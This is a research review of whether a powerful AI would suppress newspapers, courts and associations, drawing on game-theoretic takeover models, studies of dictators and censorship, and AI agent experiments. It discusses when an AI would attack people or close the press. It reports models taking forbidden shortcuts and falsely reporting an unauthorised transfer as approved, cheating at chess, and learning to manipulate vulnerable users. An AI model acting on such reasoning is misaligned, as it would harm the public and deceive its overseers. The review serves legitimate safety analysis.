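Salib and Goldstein want to change the law so that people and AIs gain more from trade than from conflict. They focus mainly on AIs that people can't reliably control but that can't be sure of defeating people. At present an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist. That gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

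They illustrate the danger with a simple game. If people and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had left each other alone. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

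Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing power, and either side could go to court if the other broke the deal. In their example, each side earns 3 points per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than it could have gained from an attack.

That calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein expect would generally just increase the number of trades required. But with a discount factor of d per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, this means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year. Many agents could be that patient, but almost none could be patient enough if they traded only once a year. The argument therefore works only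 if the agents are patient and either trade often or gain a lot from each trade.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But an AI might think it could win everything by force, which none of those investors could have done.

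Even if each side would gain more from trade than from a successful attack, a side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack first. Each side therefore needs to know what the other is planning. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights, partly because compromise is harder when neither side knows how strong the other is. By the same reasoning, independent reporters would be useful to an AI seeking to trade, because they could confirm that it had no plans to attack. An AI preparing an attack would have a reason to remove them.

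Contracts also require a court that neither side controls, so an AI that relies on trade has a reason to preserve at least one independent institution. Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a legal process before it takes anything, because people would then invest more. But Olson argues that subjects can never fully trust an autocrat's promises, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge. A court would reassure people only if the AI had given up the power to ignore it.

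### The odds of winning

An AI's choice between attack and cooperation also depends on how likely it is to win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of winning, is less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. Its attack would be less likely to succeed, so it would also be less likely to attack.

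If winning is worth W to the AI, losing is worth L, cooperating is worth C and its chance of winning is p, it should attack only if:

pW + (1 − p)L > C

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing 0 and cooperating 40. The AI attacks only if its chance of winning is above 40%. People can make an attack less attractive by raising C, the value of cooperating. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between an AI's payoffs from cooperating and from winning.

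People could have to offer a very large share of resources to persuade an AI that always wants more not to attempt a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that values every additional unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of a successful takeover. People would have to offer it more than half of all resources, and it might not believe they would keep their promise. An AI that could do everything it wanted with a tenth of the world's resources would gain nothing from a takeover if people offered it that tenth.

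A newspaper or an association can change these odds. Suppose the AI in the example has a 30% chance of winning while the press is free, because reporters would notice its preparations, and a 60% chance if it closes the press first. With a free press, it cooperates and gets 40. If it closes the press and then attacks, it can expect 60. But closing the press also warns people. If the chance that they respond by shutting the AI down is r, it can expect only 60(1 − r), so the plan is worthwhile only if r is below a third. The cautious AI that Shulman describes would therefore leave a newspaper open if people would see closing it as a sign of an attack.

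### Producers and the press

In all these models, the AI has a reason to protect people's ability to produce things, but little else. Thompson acknowledges that his argument about taxation applies equally well to slavery, since a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if doing so increased what it could extract from them. Such an AI might have no reason to give them a newspaper. Salib and Goldstein observe that courts in the United States enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote in many elections, and of foreign corporations that have no right to free speech when they operate abroad. They use these examples to show that AIs could have economic rights without political ones, but an AI could make the same arrangement for people.

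A newspaper may make people more productive, for example by exposing corrupt officials, and an AI that taxes them would receive a share of the gain. Suppose the AI takes a third of all output, which gives it 40 points a year, and has a discount factor of 0.95. If the newspaper raises output by 9 points a year, the AI gains 3. But if the newspaper also raises the yearly chance that people overthrow the AI by one percentage point, the AI loses 7.6 points in expectation, because its future taxes are worth 760 points today. The AI would then do better to close the newspaper. This might still be true if the population were more productive, because the AI would have more to lose.

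The case for keeping newspapers and associations is stronger when the AI's restraint depends on how people could respond. Thompson treats humanity as a single player that observes what the AI does and then acts, but real people have to find out what happened and sometimes have to agree on what to do about it.

| What restrains the AI | What people have to do | What helps them do it |
|---|---|---|
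| Sanctions | Detect a theft and punish it together | News and organisation |
| Rival AIs | Learn that another region is better, and move there | News, and sometimes help with moving |
| A stake in future output | Keep producing if the AI leaves them enough | Neither, once they know what the AI takes |
| Payment in advance | Produce no surplus until the AI pays | Organisation, if they want to bargain over the price |

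People can withhold their output without an association. A miner who expects any extra zinc to be stolen will stop digging. But the miner has to expect the theft, and may learn of the risk from the news.

Suppose ten districts each pay the AI 4 points a year in tax, and the AI has enough robots to seize only one district a year. Seizing a district brings in 10 points at once and 1 point a year after that. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI gains 6 points this year by seizing one district and loses future income worth 3 points today. If the other nine districts don't hear about the seizure, the AI gains overall and can seize another district next year. If a newspaper reports the seizure and people everywhere stop producing a surplus, the future loss is worth 30 points, and the AI is better off taxing all ten.

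So the newspaper protects the miners, which gives this AI a motive to close it. An AI with a discount factor of 0.7 would have no such motive, because it would tax the districts with or without a newspaper.

Bargaining for better terms is harder than giving up, because it requires many people to hold out at once. Olson explains why large groups rarely manage this. In a society of a million people, someone who joins a strike or a revolt bears the full burden of taking part but gets about a millionth of the benefit. Small groups do better, since each member gets a noticeable share and can see whether the others are doing their part. This is why Olson thinks subjects rarely overthrow a ruler merely because they would be better off without him. A residents' association or a trade union can help people overcome this problem, which returns if a ruler dissolves the organization.

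Suppose a miners' union threatens to strike and gets the AI to cut its yearly tax from 40 points to 30. With a discount factor of 0.95, dissolving the union would be worth 200 points to the AI, less whatever it spent doing so and whatever output angry miners withheld. The union's success could also hurt the miners. With S at 100 and s at 10, the lowest discount factor at which the AI would choose taxing over seizing everything rises from 0.67 to 0.78. An AI with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore accept 40 points a year but would seize everything if it could get only 30.

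In Olson's account, independent power survives when no leader or group is strong enough to overpower the others, as in England after the civil wars of the seventeenth century. He does not expect rulers to tolerate it out of self-interest. By that reasoning, several evenly matched AIs might leave room for independent courts and associations, provided they could not divide up the territory and each rule a part. A single dominant AI would more likely let the newspaper keep printing zinc prices and weather forecasts, which help people produce more, but stop it from printing anything about the AI.

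## Evidence from human rulers: media, associations and resource wealth

Human governments have decided for centuries how to treat newspapers and associations, and researchers have measured some of those decisions. The results can show how a ruler's choice changes when the ruler has more money, faces more outlets or fears a better-organised public. But every ruler so far has been human and most have wanted similar things, so the results can't show that agents with very different final goals would choose alike.

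### Oil and press freedom

Dictators dislike free media, yet many dictatorships have media that are partly or almost entirely free. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, explain this by the dictator's need for reporters to monitor his officials, which he weighs against the risk of revolt. A dictator who relies on taxes from farms and factories needs honest officials, because these businesses bring in little tax if local officials steal from them. An oil field brings in money even if most officials are corrupt, so a dictator with oil has less reason to allow free media.

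To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dictator collects 40 points a year from the ordinary economy if officials cheat him and 50 if a free press keeps them honest. The free press also carries a 10% chance of a revolution in which he loses everything. With 20 points of oil income, he expects 63 points (0.9 × 70) with a free press and 60 without one, so he allows it. With 100 points of oil income, he expects 135 points (0.9 × 150) with a free press and 140 without one, so he shuts it down.

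More generally, let Y be his ordinary income when officials cheat, B the extra income from honest officials, R his oil income and π the chance of revolution. A free press is worthwhile for him when:

(1 − π)B > π(Y + R)

More oil gives the dictator more to lose without making honest officials more useful, so it raises only the right-hand side. Growth in the ordinary economy usually raises both sides, since honest officials matter more when there is more to steal. A country can therefore grow rich from industry without its ruler losing his interest in having a free press. An AI with its own solar panels and robot factories would be in the same position as the oil-rich dictator.

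Egorov and colleagues tested the theory on panel data, which follow many countries over several years. In simplified form, the regression is:

Media freedom = country constant + β × (oil wealth) + controls + error

The separate constant for each country, known as a fixed effect, absorbs anything about the country that stays the same, such as its colonial history. The estimate of β therefore depends on whether a country's press becomes less free as its own oil wealth grows, and not on whether Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden. The controls include income, the level of democracy, and the size of the country and its government. Egorov and colleagues found that oil went with less media freedom, and that the effect was strongest in non-democratic countries. (Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its press is among the freest in the world.)

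This is the most direct evidence that holding resources makes a ruler more willing to silence rival sources. Louie's undergraduate thesis, *Exploring Variation in Informational Freedom Among Autocracies* (2023), extends it with data from 1992 to 2017 and finds that income from other natural resources has the same negative effect. Ross reviews the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and judges that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, though he also points to weaknesses and unsolved puzzles in the research.

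Not every measure of oil gives this result. Townsend (2009), in *Friedman's First Law fails*, examined countries where oil revenue makes up a large share of the economy and found that oil prices do not predict freedom. This challenges the result less than it may seem to, because price is only one part of oil wealth and freedom covers much more than the press. But it counts against any simple rule that rulers tighten control whenever money comes in.

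Oil money can pay for control as well as reduce the need for reporters. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the state gas monopoly Gazprom took over media outlets that had criticised the Kremlin, and the state oil company Rosneft absorbed the assets of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had been funding opposition politicians and civil society groups. The article questions whether oil determined Russia's political course. Even if it did, the takeovers show a different mechanism from the one in the model, because a ruler might value reporters as much as ever and still silence them once he could afford to. The regressions can't easily separate these explanations. An AI that still needed people's work would have a reason to keep the press if oil matters because it replaces taxpayers, but might buy the press anyway if oil matters because it pays for takeovers.

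Petrova found that inequality, by contrast, is most strongly associated with lower media freedom in democracies. This fits her theory that the rich pay to influence the media because voters' opinions affect taxes. Wealth therefore reduces media freedom in both democracies and dictatorships, but for different reasons. The AI in the city is more like Petrova's rich citizens than an oil-rich dictator because it needs approvals.

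### The price of television in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept receipts for his bribes, which few rulers do. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, made them sign contracts, and filmed many of them taking the cash. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the receipts and tapes from 1998 to 2000 to work out how much he paid to undermine each check on the government.

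| Target | Approximate total per month |
|---|---|
| Enough politicians for a majority in Congress | under $300,000 |
| Judges | $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television channels | over $3 million |

The most popular channel, Channel 4, got $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 got $500,000 and signed a contract letting Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article. McMillan and Zoido conclude from these prices that television was the strongest check on the government.

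Bargaining power probably explains part of the difference in price. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress after the 2000 election, so Montesinos needed only ten more for a majority and could choose among 69 opposition members. He bought 17, five of whom stayed in their own parties as informants. If one politician asked for too much, Montesinos could try another. But he had to buy every widely watched channel, because a single honest one could expose him. Channel owners were also richer than judges, though McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains much, since many channels were deep in debt.

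They also argue that more was at stake with television. Citizens can restrain a government if enough of them act together, but each has to expect the others to join in. This is much easier when everyone has seen a scandal on the evening news and knows that the others have seen it too. Television in Peru was therefore a rival information source that also helped citizens coordinate, as associations do.

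Control of one institution made it easier to control the others. McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the media was valuable to Montesinos on its own and more valuable when he also controlled the judiciary, but that controlling the judiciary was worth nothing to him without the media. Honest judges could hardly expose corrupt ones if no channel would report it.

Montesinos preferred capturing media outlets to removing them, and the backlash over Channel 2 suggests why. In 1997 its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, broadcast reports on torture by the secret police and on Montesinos's income. Ivcher later said he had already turned down $19 million for a government veto over the news. The Interior Ministry stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which by law he needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. Demonstrators filled the streets of Lima,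 the country's bishops protested, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government. Even in this hostile takeover, the channel stayed on the air, broadcasting propaganda for Fujimori.

Montesinos also lost little information by silencing reporters. He tapped the phones of enemies and allies, and 25 screens in his office showed live video from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. He once offered a channel owner a team of secret agents as an investigative unit. An AI with sensors all over a city would have a similar advantage. However, Montesinos's cameras were aimed at people who might betray him, so they would not have detected a hazard such as a mine shaft.

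Montesinos left one television outlet alone: Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, may have cared too much about its reputation to take a bribe. Montesinos once remarked that an opposition candidate's press conference "never existed" because no television channel had shown it, although Channel N had. In September 2000, Channel N began repeatedly showing a tape of him paying a congressman $15,000 a month to change sides. The other channels soon followed despite his threats, and the government collapsed.

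The smallest outlet mattered most once it had proof that nobody could explain away. An AI that judged outlets by audience size, as Montesinos did, would make the same mistake, but one that saw any outlet as a potential threat would have a reason to target even the smallest ones.

### Why ten newspapers cost more than ten times as much

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled the problem Montesinos faced with television. An incumbent politician is good or bad, and if she is bad, the media may find proof. She can then offer each outlet money to suppress the story. Let r be what staying in office is worth to her, n the number of outlets, and a the revenue an outlet would earn if it alone had the story. She has to spend τ for each unit of money an outlet receives, where τ is a transaction cost that reflects how hard it is to get money to the media.

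One might expect an outlet to want only its share of the audience, a/n, as compensation. But suppose every other outlet has agreed to keep quiet. The last one could then publish alone and earn the whole of a, so she has to pay it at least τa. The same reasoning applies to each of the others. Silencing all of them costs nτa, and she does it only if:

n < r/(τa)

If staying in office is worth 90 points to the ruler, an exclusive story earns an outlet 10 and τ is 2, buying each outlet's silence costs her 20 points (10 × 2). She will pay 80 points to silence four outlets. If there are five, she would have to pay 100, so she buys none, because a single honest outlet would inform every voter. If each outlet would instead settle for what its share of the audience is worth, the total cost would stay at 20 however many outlets there were, and adding more would not protect voters.

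Besley and Prat compared their predictions with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the main newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five newspapers had more than three quarters of the market, the figures were 10.8 and 5.3 years. Corruption was also higher in countries with either feature. Besley and Prat warn against inferring causation from these comparisons. Long tenure could lead to media control, since a long-serving ruler has had more time to buy newspapers.

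In an extension where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, politicians bribe only the best ones. Any proof that a weak outlet can find is so easy to find that many others have it too, and bribing them all would cost the politician more than staying in office is worth. In another extension, politicians decide how much to steal. Scandals are then rare both in countries with very independent media, because politicians behave, and in countries with very pliable media, because nobody reports the theft. If a city's newspaper never criticised its AI, the AI could therefore be behaving well or the newspaper could be captured.

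How far these results apply to an AI depends on how it would silence outlets. In Besley and Prat's model, having more outlets protects the press because each owner can refuse payment. An AI that had to pay editors would face the same rising bill as the model's politician. That would not be true if the AI could break into every newspaper's publishing system at once. The effort per outlet might then fall as the number grew, because the same attack could work on all of them. The model also leaves out anything the politician might learn from the press. Including that would make capture less attractive, as it did for the poorer dictators.

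### Complaints and crowds in China

Unlike Montesinos, Chinese censors can delete individual posts and leave the rest of a website alone. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) asked whether censors remove criticism of the state or remove posts about events that might bring people together to act, whatever those posts say about the state.

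King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, usually within a day.

The researchers then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. For each burst, they subtracted the share of posts that censors removed at other times from the share removed during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with the potential for collective action, such as protests in Inner Mongolia. It averaged −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

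That comparison alone could mean that people criticize the government more during protests. King and colleagues therefore estimated separate removal rates for critical and supportive posts. Around three events with collective action potential, censors removed about 80% of posts of both kinds. Around three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both. After a man bombed government buildings in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing, censors deleted a post that condemned him and praised the government's work, but they left up a post accusing the Yulin city government of having no limits on its immorality.

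Some of the deleted posts had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodine in salt protected against radiation led people to rush to buy salt, and censors removed posts about it. They also deleted posts on a local website supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had founded an association with more than 400 members, even though the central government supported him too. King and colleagues conclude that Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains".

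Censors also consistently removed criticism of censors, which does not fit the theory about collective action. They may see such posts as a threat to the whole system, or they may dislike being insulted.

Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, contrasts this finding with a rival view, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, note that many of the posts coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise policy proposals. Leaving up criticism that the government asked for does not show that it would tolerate criticism it did not ask for. After reanalysing the data, Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more cautious version of the original claim. Their objection narrows the range of criticism the government has been shown to tolerate, but it also strengthens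 the evidence that the government wanted the information.

The study is also limited to posts from before Xi Jinping came to power. It leaves out anything people didn't write because they feared arrest or couldn't post because software blocked it. King and colleagues think these unobserved discussions may be the ones that mattered most to the government.

Even the cautious version is relevant to the AI in the city, which would like to hear what the reporter has found without residents organising around it. The Chinese government has managed this only in part, since Qin and colleagues found that Weibo posts went on spreading protests despite censorship. Still, it has come closer than a ruler could with a printed newspaper, where the complaint and the call to a meeting appear on the same page. If an AI copied this approach, residents could go on complaining about the tram for years as long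 as nobody suggested a meeting, so independent social structures would be in more danger than rival information sources.

Guriev and Treisman give a reason to doubt that complaints are always so harmless. In their theory, modern dictators survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, and citizens overthrow a dictator they decide is incompetent. Citizens judge partly from propaganda and from what the informed elite reports through independent media, but also from their own living standards, which censorship can't hide from them. A dictator should therefore suppress criticism of his competence in particular. Attacks on a city like Yulin may do little damage because readers blame local officials, but this can't explain why censors also spared posts attacking the Party itself.

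If Guriev and Treisman are right, a ruler who really is competent has less to fear from honest reporting. A very capable AI could still have reason to fear it, because the AI might run public services perfectly and yet have a goal that people would reject. A reporter who uncovered that goal would do it more harm than one who checked how well the services ran.

### States and firms that stop needing people

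Rulers in all these studies act deliberately to keep power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI tries to gain or keep power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems could not run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI could gradually replace people in each of these roles through decisions that are individually sensible.

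A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so even a reluctant employer may have to follow. A state can then tax AI-run companies and use machines for policing and administration. It no longer loses much revenue if workers strike, and it no longer has to risk a mutiny by ordering soldiers to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of influence would reinforce each other, because companies with little need for people could use their wealth to change laws and culture in ways that would make it harder for people to regain influence.

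In this story, the newspaper could stay in print and report everything accurately, but officials would have less and less reason to respond to it. They would also have less reason to respond to the residents' association, even if it met every week to vote against the tram. The usual signs of repression would be missing, which could make the change harder to notice than anything Montesinos did.

The oil studies are the closest historical evidence for this argument. They fit it well in one respect, since rulers who need taxpayers less allow them less information. But the weaker effect in democracies suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. For example, voters who pay no tax can still remove a mayor. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people have often had to defend their votes by striking or refusing orders, and that they could no longer do so if AI replaced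 their labour. The oil studies can't fully test this reply, because even the richest oil states still need police officers and clerks.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a closely related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the resource curse. They expect powerful people and institutions to stop investing in ordinary people once AI produces most of the income. Their argument, like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, is about the incentives of whoever owns or governs the AI and does not require the AI to have goals of its own.

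In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who set out to seize power. Past coup leaders needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refused. A leader with AI systems that obeyed only him would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other institutions then adopt, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. Montesinos's network included more than 1,400 people, any of whom might have talked, whereas a successor with obedient AI might need only a dozen.

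Such a ruler could order an AI to take a newspaper offline. Residents would be no better off than if the AI had done it for a goal of its own, but the remedy would differ. Making AI more obedient would help against an AI with its own goals, but could make things worse if the person giving the orders wanted the newspaper gone.

### Where the comparison with an AI breaks down

A dictator tolerates reporters largely because his officials lie to him. An AI that ran a city through software it could inspect would not need a newspaper to check what it was told, so B in the earlier formula would shrink towards the value of what reporters could tell it about things outside its own systems, such as mine shafts. If it delegated work to other AIs that it could not inspect, it would have the same reason as the dictator to tolerate reporters.

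Censorship would also cost an AI less. King and colleagues describe Chinese websites that each employed up to 1,000 censors, who mostly read posts by hand, along with tens of thousands of internet police. An AI could read every post in a city cheaply, so it could distinguish complaints from plans to meet much more precisely than human censors can. This would make wholesale closure less necessary and selective interference more attractive.

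Human rulers have unusually strong reasons to fear losing power. After the tape came out, Fujimori fled to Japan and Montesinos ended up in prison. A ruler who fears prison or death may find even a small risk of revolt intolerable. How much an AI would lose if people switched it off or retrained it depends on its goal. For example, an AI that wanted only to finish one tram line might lose nothing once the line was open.

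People also evolved to care about status, and a mayor may close a newspaper because it printed a cartoon of him. Such closures are not evidence of what a ruler with other goals would do. The oil results are more useful because vanity is probably about as common among poor dictators as among rich ones, so something else must explain the difference in their behaviour. Even so, the comparison shows how resources change the behaviour of agents that want to stay in power for human reasons, and an AI might not have those reasons.

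Finally, human rulers need human staff, who can leak evidence against them. Nobody knows how the tape that brought down Fujimori left Montesinos's office, but someone had to take it. An AI without staff would have no one to leak evidence, so outsiders would depend much more on the records the system kept and on whether it could alter them.

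## Experiments with AI models

Experiments avoid one weakness of the historical evidence because they study AI models rather than human rulers. But no published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an AI will remove a rival information source or a group's means of organising. The closest ones either put AI agents in a simulated society or give a single model a task with a tempting shortcut.

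### Societies of AI agents

In a simulated society, researchers give several AI agents a memory and a set of possible actions, then let them interact. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. A town had more than 40 places, including a library for research and a town hall for voting. Agents could post on billboards, steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. They could also punish or delete an agent if a proposal to do so got 70% support. Every town had the same rules against violence, theft, arson and deception.

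| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after four days | Rapid violence and arson | A few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | None |
| All four mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with little agreement |

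These towns had nearly everything a direct test would need, since an agent could burn down the library or call a vote to delete someone who was rallying opposition. But the agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator rather than goals that a well-informed public would threaten. The main crime measure also adds punches, thefts and fires together, so a burned library counts the same as a burned shop.

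The results depended heavily on the model. With the same roles and rules, agents running on one model built a stable town, while those running on another were all dead within four days. It is hard to see what goal the violence in the Grok town served, since dead agents can't pursue any goal. Agents running on the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town, so testing one model alone may not predict how it acts among others.

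In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five AI agents live off a shared resource and write their own laws as short computer programs, which can include exile. How readily they sacrificed a member depended on how scarce the resource was and on a single sentence of framing. Agents that already had resources were much less willing to exile anyone. This is the opposite of what happened with oil and press freedom, but the two results are compatible. Exile frees up the exiled member's share of the resource, which agents with savings need less. Oil reduces a dictator's need for a newspaper but not the threat the newspaper poses.

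*PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that bears more directly on independent institutions. Agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that punished nobody. Agents built on models trained for reasoning systematically chose the institution without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with punishment and cooperated. The reasoning agents avoided an institution that would have constrained them, but they had no option to abolish it.

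Other simulations could become direct tests with small changes. Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) leave written texts, some of which set out rules for working together, and any agent that finds a text can alter or destroy it. Researchers could give some agents a goal that a particular text hinders, then count how often those agents destroy it. By contrast, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies cooperation among four agents with unequal power, leaves out communication and coalitions, so the weaker agents have no organisation for the stronger ones to break up.

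*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a simulation in which researchers tried to slow the spread of misinformation on a platform of simulated people. Encouraging comments did little, but labelling information for accuracy worked, and so did blocking particular influencers, especially in networks where a few people have most of the connections. An AI that wanted to stop a true story might therefore need to silence only a few well-connected people, which would probably be cheaper than buying every outlet, as Montesinos tried to do in Peru. However, the simulated people were language models, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls it a major open question whether results like these carry over to real people.

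### Models that take a shortcut

Some tests of instrumental convergence ask a model only for a written answer. He and colleagues published one in 2025, in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. It consists of 76 scenarios in six categories, such as deception and self-replication, and none of the categories covers closing down someone else's source of information. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scenarios to study how easily a prompt can change the answers. Each prompt ends with a short addition that either encourages or forbids such strategies, and a second model judges whether the answer proposes or endorses one. The measure of interest is:

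Steering sensitivity = share of convergent answers when encouraged − share when forbidden

The larger this number is, the less an answer tells us about any goal the model has apart from the prompt.

Written answers can also overstate what models would do. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models with questionnaires designed to detect authoritarian attitudes in people. All of them agreed with authoritarian statements to a substantial degree, but they expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. A model that endorses press censorship in a questionnaire may therefore not support it when carrying out a task.

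In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied models' actions by giving ten models seven office tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to run out of budget. The model can scale services down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the model has to find it among the files and tools.

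Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried each version three times. That makes 210 runs per version and 1,680 in total.

| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, but the model is watched | 6 (2.9%) |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, but success is critical and the framing is existential | 3 (1.4%) |
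| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. In 18 of those they broke no rule, because the shortcut was permitted. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. (With 168 runs per model, a score of zero is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.)

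The best evidence for an instrumental explanation is that, in the two versions that permitted the shortcut, the models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. The large effect of blocking the official procedure also supports this explanation. It fits an earlier experiment, described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), in which models playing chess against a very strong program sometimes cheated, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play.

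Raising the stakes made no difference, but the official procedure worked in those versions, so a model could succeed without breaking a rule. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models were not calculating. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not combine high stakes with a blocked procedure, the case in which a calculating agent would be expected to break rules most often.

These results suggest that the city's AI would usually leave the newspaper alone if it had other ways to win approval, even if closing the newspaper would be quicker. The risk would be higher if the newspaper had left the AI no permitted way to win approval. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Designers could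 likewise let the city's AI report that residents will not approve the incinerator, and count that as an acceptable result.

The models had rarely overlooked the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of them the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that set out the limits. Some final reports were also false, including one that described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. The researchers could tell because they had a separate record of what happened, but a manager with only the model's report would probably have believed it.

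In other experiments, models have sometimes acted to avoid human control, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions may explain much of one prominent result.

The benchmark is limited because its tasks are short and have no live users or lasting consequences. The shortcuts also differ from task to task, whereas support for convergence would require models with many different goals to choose the *same* action, such as closing a newspaper.

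### Help for people who want power

An AI or a person trying to silence a newspaper might ask other AIs for help instead of human staff, who sometimes refuse, so it matters how often AIs refuse. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests from users who wanted to shift power. Some users wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, others wanted another party to lose power, and others wanted to take that party's power for themselves. The kinds of power included attention and epistemic authority (being trusted as a source of information), both of which a newspaper has.

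Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6% of requests to take someone else's power. This order held for all 24 models. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. These rates suggest that models would refuse to help with a plan against one reporter less often than with a plan against the public. Even when the target was a society, the models gave at least some help in most cases.

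The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. A user who could choose freely among them would therefore face little resistance, much as Montesinos could turn to another congressman when one asked for too much. Protection would be greater if every available model refused, but a single exception would undo it.

Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent. This roughly doubled the odds of refusal for each kind of power request. If the city's AI asked other AIs to help it take influence away from the newspaper, they would be more likely to refuse than if the mayor asked. Martorell and colleagues point out that this result also gives AI agents an incentive to pose as human.

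These figures measure a model's first answer to a single message, with its reasoning switched off. An early analysis of eight models suggests that models refuse less often when they reason. The requests also didn't specify methods, so a user might have asked how to win influence over a rival's readers, but not how to take down the rival's website. A model that helps a user gain power would not necessarily seek power for itself.

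### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested a goal very similar to the city AI's goal of winning approval. It used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, which stood in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

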